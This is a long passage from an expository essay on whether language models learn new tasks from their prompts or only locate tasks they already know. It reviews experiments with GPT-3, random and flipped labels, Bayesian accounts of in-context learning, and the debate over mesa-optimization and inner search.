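On Curie, the colon prompt with no examples beat OpenAI's wording with ten. Adding ten examples to the colon prompt raised its score by a tenth of a point, while adding one lowered it by almost six points. Reynolds and McDonell read the output and found that the score fell because the model had treated the example as part of a continuing story and carried its subject matter into the next translation. It is hard to see why a correct translation would make the model worse if it were learning to translate from the examples.

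The result is narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. No prompt without examples came near the 38.3 that OpenAI had reported for 64 examples, which Reynolds and McDonell could not rerun because their access was limited. Most of their reruns of OpenAI's prompts also scored well below the published figures, and they could only guess why. They tested only one task, on two of the smaller models. They wrote that simple rewording also improved most of the worst no-example prompts in the 2020 paper, but gave no numbers. They concluded that GPT-3 is "often" not learning the task from its examples, which seems to me about right for translation but unproven for much else.

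A low average translation score can mean that the model translates every sentence badly, or that it translates some well and doesn't attempt the others. Reynolds and McDonell noticed that with OpenAI's no-example prompt, the model often continued in French or printed blanks, as if for a student to fill in. They predicted that without these failures, the scores with no examples and with 64 would be close. In the 2021 post *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist reports that a blogger called janus later tested this prediction, and that the results seemed to confirm it. On this view, the examples helped by informing "an already competent translator" that someone wanted a translation.

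The same post challenges OpenAI's main reason for using the term meta-learning, which was that larger models gain more from examples. A few-shot score depends on both the ability to guess what the prompt's writer wants and the ability to do it, and larger models are better at both. janus had also compared prompts that describe the task with control prompts that don't hint at it. In larger models, the description alone accounted for a larger share of the few-shot score, and the examples for a smaller share.

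In a reply to that post, janus gave an example other than translation. GPT-3 sorted lists of five integers correctly 28 percent of the time when a plain sentence described the task, 50 percent with ten examples, and 76 percent with no examples but a prompt that imitated Python documentation. The best prompt gave no extra information about how to sort. Still, janus thought GPT-3 was capable of meta-learning and objected only that the term is often misleading, especially for tasks like translation. The blogger who wrote the original post doubted that GPT-3 had a sorting routine at all, and suspected that it was averaging over compressed memories of programming tutorials. If that is right, "locating a task" is a loose description, because the model has no single stored skill to find.

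### Selection as a calculation

None of this explains how a text predictor would come to select tasks. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed a mechanism in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assumed that every training document has a hidden "concept" that governs how its text unfolds. In short biographies, for instance, a name tends to be followed by a nationality and then an occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. Given a prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, the same inference leads it to continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

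If the model has fitted its training text perfectly, its prediction is an average over all concepts:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The first factor is the model's prediction given the concept. The second is the probability of that concept given the prompt, which weights that prediction. Examples in the prompt change these weights, and once nearly all the weight is on one concept, the model behaves as if it had learned that task.

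Take a model that knows just two tasks, A and B. Before it reads any examples, A has a probability of 0.9 and B of 0.1. Each example in the prompt has a probability of 0.2 if the task is A and 0.8 if it is B. After three examples, Bayes' rule gives:

p(B) = (0.1 × 0.8³) / (0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.2³) = 0.0512 / 0.0584 ≈ 0.88

The model has gone from near certainty that the task is A to near certainty that it is B, and it has learned nothing about how to do B. Suppose further that a large model answers correctly 90 percent of the time when it attempts B, that a small one manages 30 percent, and that attempting A always gives a wrong answer. If each model attempts B as often as its probability suggests, their scores are:

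| Examples | Probability of B | Large model, % correct | Small model, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 9 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 28 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 58 | 19 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 79 | 26 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 87 | 29 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 89 | 30 |

These look like learning curves, and the large model's is steeper, even though both models infer exactly the same things from the examples. The steeper curves that OpenAI found in larger models are therefore weak evidence that larger models learn better. As for the question about the fiftieth sum, each example in the table multiplies the odds on B by four, so the odds exceed 100,000 to 1 after ten examples, and a fiftieth has no visible effect.

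Real prompts are messier, because they string together examples that would rarely follow one another in ordinary text. A biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that selection still works if the examples carry enough signal to outweigh this noise. For every rival concept, they require:

KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε(start) + ε(delimiter)

Each term on the left measures how much the rival's predictions for one token of an example differ, on average, from those of the true concept. The terms on the right bound the error from starting each example afresh and from the separators between examples. When the condition holds, a rival's weight relative to the true concept shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, just as A's shrinks by a factor of four with each example in the two-task case. In the limit of many examples, the model's top answer is the best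 possible. Longer examples also help, because they add terms on the left.

To test the theory, the researchers built an artificial dataset called GINC, with 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. Each document came from one of five concepts. Each concept is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves randomly between hidden states and emits tokens, with its own transition probabilities. The researchers trained small transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, to predict this text, then gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. In the version with a 50-token vocabulary, at 64 examples of ten tokens each, a 4-layer transformer reached 60 percent, a 16-layer one 85 percent and an LSTM 96 percent. When the training text came from a single concept, or from random transitions with no underlying concepts, extra examples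 didn't help.

Models trained on GINC also reproduced some of GPT-3's oddities. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points, and in some settings a prompt with no examples beat one with a few, as happened with GPT-3 on LAMBADA. Simple accounts of learning from examples don't easily explain why a few examples would lower accuracy. Xie and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar layout of a few-shot prompt lowers it until there are enough examples to compensate.

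The test most relevant to the dispute about GPT-3 used prompts from five concepts that had not appeared in training, and in-context learning failed on them. Task location predicts this failure, but training on only five concepts doesn't favor a general method, and Gwern argued that variety is what makes a general method worthwhile. The theorem can't settle the matter for GPT-3 either, because it assumes that the prompt's task is among the concepts behind the training text. It proves that selection is enough to produce in-context learning, but not that selection is all GPT-3 does. The theory also doesn't explain why the 16-layer transformer did better in context than a 12-layer one that predicted the training distribution equally well.

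Evidence from full-sized language models is mixed. A Stanford AI Lab blog post explaining the theory cites a finding that GPT-J was much better at arithmetic on numbers that occur often in its training text. It also cites experiments in which random answers in the examples barely lowered scores. Both results fit a model that relies on what it already knows. However, *AutoElicit* (2024) cites other 2024 work showing that language models break a rule that Bayesian learners must obey when the order of the data carries no information. If such a learner gives an outcome B a probability of 0.31, its probability for B after the next example, averaged over its own predictions of that example, must also be 0.31. A model that violates this rule is not doing exact Bayesian inference, though it could still be selecting tasks by a rougher method.

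### Where locating shades into learning

Demski replied that the distinction gets "very, very fuzzy at the boundaries" and gave the example of literary parodies of Harry Potter. A model that writes one after a minimal demonstration draws on much that it already knew about Harry Potter and the style it imitates. It could not relearn all that in an alien language with its weights frozen. But it is also doing well at something new, and it seems odd to say it found that particular parody among its stored tasks.

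*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) gives a simpler example of the same kind. If a prompt states that 1 + 3 = 5 and 7 + 12 = 20 and then asks for 8 + 3, a language model will answer 12. The rule only adds one to an ordinary sum, though nostalgebraist thought it would be remarkable for a language model to handle made-up arithmetic like this. The Stanford AI Lab post describes a test in which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports, and suggests that a concept may be made up of several parts. A model could then select a familiar operation, such as swapping labels, and apply it to familiar categories that it had never seen combined that way. This would make the results consistent with task location, but the more combinations a model can select from, the less selecting one differs from learning.

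The mathematics doesn't separate selecting a known task from learning a new one either. A good bandit player also uses Bayes' rule to weigh hypotheses, but the hypotheses are all the possible win probabilities between 0 and 1, not just two tasks. Most people would call that learning. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes work in which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor even on kinds of function absent from their training. Evidence of Bayesian reasoning therefore doesn't support either side until someone establishes which hypotheses the model is choosing among.

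A fair test needs a rule that the model can't have stored and can't put together from one or two familiar parts. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) comes close to this by using simple artificial languages drawn at random. Language models predicted the next token in these languages worse than n-gram models, which count what has followed the last few tokens. This result favours task location, although a model can do worse than a good counting method and still learn something.

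A sharper test would use numbers. Each example would consist of 20 random inputs and one output, which is the sum of the inputs after each has been multiplied by its own secret coefficient. The researchers would draw the coefficients after training had ended. A model that picks the closest rule from a modest number of stored rules should stop improving after a few examples, with a sizeable error left over, while a model that works out the coefficients should keep improving. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and the model always uses the smallest coefficients that fit the examples so far, its expected squared error falls by a twentieth of the starting value with each example and reaches zero at the twentieth. A defender of task location could still answer that the model has located the familiar task of fitting coefficients to data, but that task is itself a learning procedure.

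## The view that every good predictor adapts, so nothing follows about inner search

In August 2020, Rohin Shah objected to Scholl's post. He accepted that the bandit networks learn in their activations but denied that this shows whether they search. When a player can't see everything that matters, the best policy has to depend on what the player has seen so far, and training that selects for good policies will tend to find one that does. Shah called this "extremely basic RL [reinforcement learning] theory". In a comment on Demski's post, he compared it to a network playing Pong, which has to look at where the ball is before it moves the paddle.

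The DeepMind group's two-armed bandit makes the argument easy to check. A player who ignores past results averages 0.5 per pull. A player who somehow knew the better arm would average 0.667. Any network that scores reliably above 0.5 must therefore be using its past results, but many different mechanisms could use them. In Bayesian terms:

P(search | gain) / P(no search | gain) = [P(search) / P(no search)] × [P(gain | search) / P(gain | no search)]

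Here "gain" means that the network improves during a game with its weights frozen. If a well-trained network would improve whether or not it searches, the last factor is about 1, and seeing the improvement should not change the odds that the network searches. Shah rated the experiments' value as evidence of a search algorithm at "~zero". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been astonished by the result, became less sure after reading this. He suggested that the result might be evidence only to people who hadn't understood the theory well enough to predict it.

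Part of the disagreement was about terminology. In his comment on Demski's post, Shah was fairly confident that learning was not continuing in the activations. When Scholl questioned him, he agreed that it was, in his own sense of "learning". He said that "conditioning on observations" and "giving rise to a separate learning algorithm" were both reasonable descriptions, but objected to treating the second as new information.

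The argument also applies directly to GPT-3. A text predictor that ignored the earlier words in a document could do no better than assign each token a probability equal to its overall frequency.

Shah had already written about GPT-3 in a draft opinion for his Alignment Newsletter. He called the model a "powerful demonstration" of an idea he had long heard people discuss quietly, that ordinary gradient descent on diverse enough tasks could produce general reasoning that adapts quickly to new ones. He thought the results gave some support to the worry about inner alignment, which assumes that networks can learn to optimize. But they supported the idea that networks learn to "reason generally", not that they search in pursuit of a mesa-objective.

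Like nostalgebraist, Shah wondered why GPT-3 would need fifty examples to identify addition. He inferred that some general reasoning ability grows with model size, because larger models need fewer examples to reach a given score. The calculation with tasks A and B weakens that inference, since a larger model can need fewer examples just by being better at the task.

### From a weather table to a learner

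Demski's weather example shows how a predictor can come to look like a learner by small steps. In the first stage, rainy days always come in pairs, and a model that knows this predicts the second day. Nobody would call that learning. In the second, rain can last longer than two days, and a rainy day makes another more likely. The model's predictions on the "rainy day task" improve after it sees one rainy day, which Demski jokingly labelled "One-shot learning!" In the third, the chance of more rain grows with the length of the streak, so the predictions keep improving with more examples.

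Suppose that after k rainy days in a row, the chance of another is (k + 1)/(k + 2). That chance is 67 percent after one rainy day, 80 percent after three and 91 percent after nine. A fixed table with one entry for each length of streak predicts this weather as well as anything can. If the rain continues, the table's loss on the next day falls from 0.41 after one rainy day to 0.10 after nine. Those losses, plotted against the number of rainy days, form an in-context learning curve, even though the table never changes.

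In the last stage of Demski's example, the rules governing the weather change over time. Rain and sun alternate for a while, then long streaks become more likely to end, then a pattern such as rain, rain, sun repeats. A good model now has to infer which pattern currently holds, and it begins to resemble a general-purpose learning algorithm. Demski argued that it could still be one very good model of the weather, with no second model inside it. But he added that, at some level of complexity, a general method of adapting may be easier to learn than all the particular things to adapt to, and he thought that might count as mesa-optimization. The example shows that a learning curve doesn't require an inner learner, but it leaves open whether training on data as varied as GPT-3's would produce one.

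### Eight heads in ten

Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind set out the theory behind this position in 2019. They considered a network with memory that trains on many short episodes. Each episode has a hidden setting θ, such as the bias of a coin, which the network never sees. After any history h of observations, let p be the true distribution of the next observation across all episodes that could have begun with h, and let π be the network's prediction. The average loss at that point is:

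average loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ π)

The first term, the entropy of p, is uncertainty that no predictor can remove. The second measures how far the prediction is from p and is zero only when the two are equal. The true distribution p is the same weighted average as in the hidden-concept model of Xie and colleagues, with settings in place of concepts. Therefore, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it, a network that reaches the lowest possible loss predicts exactly as a Bayesian would.

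Recomputing that average at each step could take a lot of work, but a short summary of the history is often enough. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic if the full record would add nothing useful for the task. For coin tosses, as for one arm of a bandit, the summary is two counts, and the same rule applies if every bias was equally likely beforehand. Both counts start at 1, each toss adds 1 to the count for heads or the count for tails, and the chance of heads on the next toss is the heads count divided by the total. After 8 heads in 10 tosses, the counts are 9 and 3, so the chance of another head is 9/12, or 75 percent.

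This rule learns from data and is the best possible rule for these coins, but it only adds and divides. It compares no candidates and contains no objective, so it isn't an optimizer under the 2019 definition. An urn of balls can implement it. The urn starts with one white ball and one black ball, and a white ball is added for every head and a black ball for every tail. After the ten tosses it holds 9 white balls and 3 black, and the chance of drawing white equals the correct probability of heads on the next toss.

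The predictor learns from training which coins are common and how to update on the tosses in the prompt. If most coins in the training episodes had favoured tails, so that the starting counts were 1 head and 5 tails, the same ten tosses would give 9/16, or about 56 percent.

A different program could reach 75 percent by search. It could use the counts to calculate the expected loss of every prediction from 0 to 100 percent, then choose the one with the lowest loss. That program would be an optimizer, but its predictions would match the counting rule's on every toss, so we could not tell the two apart by testing their predictions on coins. This is the simplest case of Shah's claim about behaviour.

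### What trained networks keep track of

Ortega and colleagues had also claimed that trained networks carry out the Bayesian updates internally. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested both claims on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit tasks, all simple enough for the researchers to compute the optimal behaviour. The recurrent networks were trained on 20-step episodes, for 10 million training steps on the prediction tasks and 100 million on the bandits. Vladimir Mikulik had also co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization*.

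Across ten training runs per task, the networks' behaviour differed between runs at first but became "virtually indistinguishable" from the optimum. In the examples Mikulik and colleagues plotted, the networks also kept up with the optimal player for 30 steps, ten more than they had trained on.

Mikulik and colleagues fed a network and an ideal Bayesian program the same history and recorded their internal states to compare their mechanisms. They then trained a small separate network to translate one's states into the other's, and checked on 500 new episodes whether the translated states were close to the real ones and produced the right outputs. Translating from the trained network to the Bayesian program worked very well, but translating the other way sometimes produced wrong outputs. The researchers suspected that the trained network stores more information than it needs. For example, heads-tails-heads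 and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave the network in different states, which can't be recovered from the counts alone.

This is decent evidence for Gwern's side of the earlier argument with Wichers, since a network that crudely followed the recent winner would not preserve the full counts. It is weaker evidence that the network updates those counts as the Bayesian program does. Even untrained networks often scored well on the match between states, because a large random network tends to send every history to a different state, from which a flexible translator can recover almost anything. One of the paper's referees was unconvinced by the structural result for a related reason, that the match might come from the translator itself.

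Bandits add a complication that coins lack, because the player's choices affect what it finds out. Mikulik and colleagues define the best choice by looking ahead:

Q(a) = Σᵣ p(r | a) [r + γ maxₐ′ Q′(a′)]

Q(a) is the value of pulling arm a. The sum runs over the possible rewards r, Q′ is the value of the next pull once the counts include that reward, and γ, here 0.95, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose two pulls remain, and ignore γ. Arm A has won 5 times and lost 5, and nobody has tried arm B. Each has an estimated 50 percent chance of winning. Pulling A first and then whichever arm looks better earns 1.02 on average, while starting with B earns 1.08, because the player would learn more from a win on B. A player who works this out branch by branch is searching in the full sense of the 2019 definition. Over 20 pulls, though, two arms with two outcomes each give about a trillion branches.

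The optimal program in the experiments did not look ahead during play. The researchers had computed a number, the Gittins index, in advance for each possible record of an arm, and the program looked up the index for each of the two arms and chose the arm with the larger one. Michael Duff's 2002 thesis, which Gwern quoted in the discussion of Scholl's post, describes this kind of advance work as "compiling" a learning strategy that an agent can then load. Training might do the same for a network, in which case any looking ahead would have happened before the game, and the network would have only the results.

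Unlike these networks, GPT-3 has no recurrent memory, but Mikulik and colleagues also trained networks without memory that reread a window of past steps. Short windows hurt performance badly. With a window as long as the episode, these networks performed almost as well as the recurrent ones on some tasks, but on others their performance levelled off at a lower level. Rereading can therefore replace memory in practice, though not always with this simple design, which lacked a transformer's attention.

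An anonymous referee independently reached the same verdict as Shah in the published reviews of *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, a 2020 paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The referee argued that training will of course find the optimal policy if the network can represent it and training rewards it most. They thought that what people call "learning how to learn" was more likely "just learning a better prior".

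The same referee identified a limit to the argument, since knowing the relevant statistics doesn't always make the decision simple. It isn't simple in chess or Go, "which is why programs use lookahead", and the networks in the paper couldn't look ahead. On a hard enough task, a network that performs well without searching may be less likely than one that searches, which would raise the last factor in the Bayesian formula above 1. Shah's argument defeats the inference from adaptation to search, but it doesn't rule out inferring search from good performance on a problem that no simple rule can solve.

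The theory also assumes that training reaches the optimum, as Mikulik and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can compute the optimal predictor for internet text, so nobody can measure how far GPT-3 falls short of it.

### What the critics of this view kept

Scholl replied to Shah that the network seemed to plan in the two-step task, but this reply fails because a fixed rule produces the same choices. He also found it hard to imagine how the RL² network could find maze exits quickly without searching for them. But the 2019 definition concerns search among options inside the system, not search by moving through a maze. A walker can get out of many mazes by keeping one hand on the wall, without comparing routes.

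A third argument from Scholl is stronger. If the prefrontal cortex performs search, and if dopamine trained it as the DeepMind group proposed, then at least one learning algorithm has produced another that searches. But both premises are about brains, and the bandit networks provide little evidence for either.

Scholl also asked why experienced researchers had been surprised by something so basic. Shah had no explanation, and he conceded that their surprise counted against his claim that specialists would find the result obvious. The concession doesn't affect the logic of his argument.

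Scholl had more trouble with the word "search". He joked that he had become a "search panpsychist", someone who sees search everywhere. The definition is broad enough to allow this, since even the program that looks up two Gittins indices compares two options and takes the one with the higher score. Shah replied that if search is that broad, any generally intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning is a mesa-optimizer by definition, and no experiment could make that more likely. If the word has a narrower meaning, the experiments don't show that it applies.

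Vaniver, another commenter, questioned whether the distinction matters. A network might approximate search well using parts that don't search, just as simple estimators can approximate the answers of calculus. Its behaviour could then be as capable, and as dangerous, as a real optimizer's. Shah's argument doesn't rebut this, but it doesn't have to, because he never offered it as reassurance. He had said that he didn't see why people tied mesa-optimization to search, and he regretted that the forum treated mesa-optimization separately from a more general failure, in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its intended objective doesn't.

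Vaniver also pointed out that developers who consider a system safe because it lacks some ability have a problem when it can learn that ability in use. Demski made a similar argument, which Shah called reasonable, about behaviour that training data no longer constrains. The second referee of the DeepMind paper raised the related concern that differences in internal states which are harmless on familiar tasks might change behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

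These worries depend on how much a system can learn after training, but none of them requires inner search. A coin predictor can learn only one number about a coin. Its developers could test it on all 1,024 sequences of ten tosses, but no one could test GPT-3 on every prompt that fits in its 2,048-token context window.

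## Does a prompt teach anything new?

Experimenters can test how much a language model learns from its prompt by putting wrong answers in the examples. If GPT-3 only recognizes tasks, the wrong answers should do little harm as long as the task stays recognizable, but if it learns from the examples, it should learn the wrong thing.

### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran such a test on six language models, from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights up to GPT-3. They used 16 classification datasets, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and ten multiple-choice ones. Each prompt held 16 examples. Some prompts gave the correct answers, or labels, while others gave labels drawn at random from the possible ones. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.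 Prompts with randomly labeled examples still usually led to much better scores than prompts with no examples. The researchers tested GPT-3 on only six of the datasets because it was expensive to run.

An ordinary learning program would learn nothing from random labels, so Min and colleagues changed other parts of the prompt to see what the examples contributed. Replacing the inputs with random news sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Leaving out the labels was about as bad as giving no examples, or worse. Adding more than eight examples hardly raised scores. These results fit a model that uses the examples to identify what kind of text, answer and layout to expect, and otherwise relies on what it learned in training.

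Min and colleagues concluded that language models "do not learn new tasks at test time" if learning is defined strictly, as picking up the connection between inputs and labels from the examples, but that they do if learning also includes adapting to the format and the range of answers. They agreed with Reynolds and McDonell that examples locate a task, but still thought examples were the easiest and least ambiguous way to do it.

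Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. They proved that if the training text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model can pick up those tasks efficiently from a prompt, and that this is more a matter of identifying the task than of learning it. The theorem covers only tasks already in the mixture.

### What a good learner would do with random labels

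The random-label result is weaker evidence against learning than it looks. Suppose a model chooses between two rules for labelling reviews, the normal one and one with "positive" and "negative" swapped. It starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the normal rule, and each example doubles the odds in favour of the rule it fits. With 16 random labels, about half fit each rule and their effects cancel. The swapped rule comes out ahead only if 13 or more of the labels are wrong, which happens about 1 percent of the time. If all 16 are wrong, the odds become about 65 to 1 in favour of the swapped rule. This model learns from the labels by ordinary statistical inference, yet random labels would hardly reduce its accuracy.

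Labels that are always wrong make a better test, and Min and colleagues tried those too, on nine datasets. With these labels, MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on few-shot prompts, kept 92 percent of the benefit of examples in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, kept 97 percent in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification. The classification results are more informative, because a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't suggest any other rule, except perhaps "answer wrongly". MetaICL evidently made almost no use of the labels, while GPT-J made some. Results also varied widely between datasets. On sentiment in financial news, even random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

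Labels matter far more to a model that has no other knowledge of the task. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a small transformer trained from scratch on artificial classification problems. Shuffling the labels in its examples cut its accuracy from 78.3 percent to 49.6 percent, which is chance level.

### Flipped labels and meaningless ones

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested much larger models on prompts with flipped labels. They gave each model 16 examples per class and 100 test cases per dataset, and scored the answers against the true labels. When every label was flipped, a model that followed its examples perfectly would score zero, and one that ignored them would score as well as usual.

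When the labels in the prompt were flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3, fell from 90.3 percent to 22.5 percent. Google's PaLM models, the largest of which has 540 billion weights, fell as low as 31 percent. The original GPT-3 fell only to about chance. The flipped labels cancelled out its knowledge of sentiment and the other tasks but didn't reverse its answers, so Wei and colleagues counted even the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 as a "small" model.

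These results don't contradict those of Min and colleagues, who tested nothing more capable than GPT-3. In terms of the two-rule model, the later models seem to move the odds further with each example, or to start with less lopsided odds. Wei and colleagues attribute the change to size, but their evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI had not published the sizes of its later models, and it had trained them differently from GPT-3. Only the PaLM models shared the same training data and differed only in size. Training clearly matters too, because Flan-PaLM, a PaLM that Google had trained further to follow instructions, never fell below chance even with every label flipped. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also found that flipped labels usually lowered performance significantly in the openly available LLaMA and Falcon models.

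A defender of task location can reply that swapping two labels is a familiar operation, which a model could select like any other. Wei and colleagues therefore also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights stayed near chance and only the largest did well. Still, a model might match "foo" to negative reviews and use its old knowledge of sentiment for the rest, in which case it would have learned only two new names from the prompt.

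The last test in "Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently" used a task that prior knowledge could not help with. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, and its label depended on which side of a hidden threshold the list fell. With 16 examples from each side, the largest version of Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, beat chance by 19 points, and no smaller version beat it by more than 9. On 100 test cases, 19 points is nearly four standard errors and 9 is less than two. The largest model had almost certainly learned something about a rule that was not in its training text, though its accuracy of 69 percent shows that it had not learned the rule well.

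### GPT-3 on rows of numbers

GPT-3 itself could learn rules like this if they were simple enough. *Who models the models that model models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested it on the classic Iris dataset, which lists four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. The dataset is all over the internet, so the author disguised it by multiplying every measurement by 14, adding 6 and rounding. The prompt contained 75 rows of four numbers, each with a label of 0, 1 or 2, and didn't mention flowers. GPT-3 then had to label the other 75 rows.

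The author also made up nine patterns of points in two dimensions, each with two classes, and gave 50 examples at a time to GPT-3. The table compares its accuracy with that of two standard methods. Nearest neighbours labels a new case by a vote of the five most similar examples, and logistic regression fits a straight boundary between the classes.

| Method | Disguised Iris, % correct | Nine invented patterns, average % correct |
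|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million weights | 89.9 | 73.7 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 93.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 95.2 | 75.7 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 95.7 | 75.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 95.7 | 81.8 |
| Logistic regression | 96.3 | 62.3 |

Memorization of the dataset probably doesn't explain GPT-3's accuracy. When the author prompted it with the first few disguised rows and let it continue, none of the more than 200 rows it produced matched a later row of the dataset. Disguising each measurement with a different formula gave nearly the same accuracy.

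By the strict standard of Min and colleagues, this is learning, since the connection between the numbers and the labels could only come from the prompt. Even the smallest model succeeded, which conflicts with the idea that only very large models learn new mappings. Perhaps size mostly affects how hard a mapping a model can learn. This problem, with four measurements and three well-separated species, is easy compared with one in 16 dimensions.

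GPT-3 still relied on prior knowledge when learning from a prompt. When the author replaced each digit with a letter according to a fixed random code, the largest model's average score on the nine patterns dropped from 75.9 percent to 58.9 percent, or to 62.0 percent with spaces between the letters. The code preserved all the information, but GPT-3 could no longer use what it had learned about the sizes of numbers. The author called the work exploratory and warned against drawing strong conclusions from the scores about how GPT-3 solved the problems. Comparing a new row with similar earlier rows would be enough to solve most of them, without searching for a rule that minimizes an error.

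### What in the training data produces learning

Nobody trained GPT-3 to learn from examples, so something in ordinary text must have favoured this ability. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues looked for the cause using images instead of words. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence showed a transformer eight labelled characters, then a ninth to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could simply memorize the labels.

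The researchers then tested the model on characters it had never seen. The prompt contained two of these characters, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so the model could not have stored the answer in its weights.

The model learned to label new characters from examples in the sequence only when the training data had two properties together. The first was burstiness, the tendency of items to occur in clusters, as a person's name does in a novel. In a bursty sequence, the character to be labelled had already appeared three times, so the model could find the answer by looking back. The second was a large number of rare classes. Performance on new characters improved as the number of training classes rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which the researchers reached by rotating and reflecting the images. With so many classes, each appears too rarely for the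 model to memorize it quickly, so looking back is more useful. Giving a character several possible labels, so that its meaning depended on the sequence, also helped.

At first, the models that learned well from the prompt remembered their training labels poorly, and vice versa. Language models can do both. Chan and colleagues got both abilities in one model by making some classes much more common than others, following Zipf's law, under which the second most common item occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies in many languages come close to this pattern. The model memorized the common classes and used the prompt for new ones. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2025) have since found that such lopsided data makes a model's choice of task more robust when prompts differ from the training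 data, but harms generalization, especially when data is scarce.

Recurrent networks of the same size failed to learn in context from the Omniglot data, and Chan and colleagues concluded that architecture matters as much as data. That can't be true of every task, because in Xie and colleagues' experiments a recurrent network learned from its prompt better than the transformers did.

### Choosing a stored rule or working out a new one

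Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran a smaller version of the test with secret coefficients, described earlier as a sharp way to separate learning from location, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained small transformers on sequences of up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs and some noise in the output. A set of eight coefficients, w, defines each task. They fixed the number of different tasks in training, M, and then tested the transformers on new tasks.

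Their design works because the best possible method is known in both cases. If the only tasks in the world are the M training tasks, the best estimate of the coefficients is a weighted average of the stored ones:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the total squared error of stored task i on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. A stored task with a total error of 1 gets about 55 times the weight of one with a total error of 3. This is task location in its purest form. If the coefficients could instead be anything, drawn from a normal distribution, the best estimate is ridge regression:

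ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X holds the inputs of the examples so far, y holds their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The formula calculates the coefficients from the examples and uses no stored tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first formula, which chooses among the stored training tasks. It did as well as possible on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks it moved towards the second formula, ridge regression, and the change became decisive between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that threshold, more training on the same tasks brought the transformer closer to the first formula, while above it, more training brought its predictions closer to ridge regression. It then solved new tasks almost as well as any method could, even though choosing among the stored tasks would have given a lower training loss.

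This is the clearest demonstration that a transformer trained only to predict can acquire a learning procedure, though it also shows that such a transformer may not acquire one. But the new tasks all belonged to one family. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep-learning theory, suggests thinking of pre-training as learning a family of procedures, from which the prompt "selects or instantiates" one. On that description, the transformer selected regression from the procedures it had already learned and then learned the coefficients from the prompt, so each side of the dispute is right about part of what it did.

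It is also unclear how closely the learned procedure matches regression. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites experiments in which transformers trained for this kind of problem failed once the distribution of prompts shifted. A program that fitted coefficients by least squares should still have worked, so the experimenters suspected that the transformers had memorized features of the training data.

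### General methods first, memorization later

Gwern argued that models learn a learning algorithm because memorizing is quicker at first, but a general method takes over when there are too many tasks to store. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) support the point about storage but find that the general method comes first and memorizing later. They trained transformers to estimate the mix of balls in an urn, to do regression, and to do classification. For each problem, they compared the transformer's predictions with those of a memorizing predictor, based only on the training tasks, and a generalizing predictor, based on every task of that kind.

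With a middling number of tasks, the transformers first behaved like the generalizing predictor and later drifted to the memorizing one. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by a trade-off between loss and complexity. In slightly simplified form, the balance between the two predictors after N steps of training is:

log (weight on memorizing / weight on generalizing) = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

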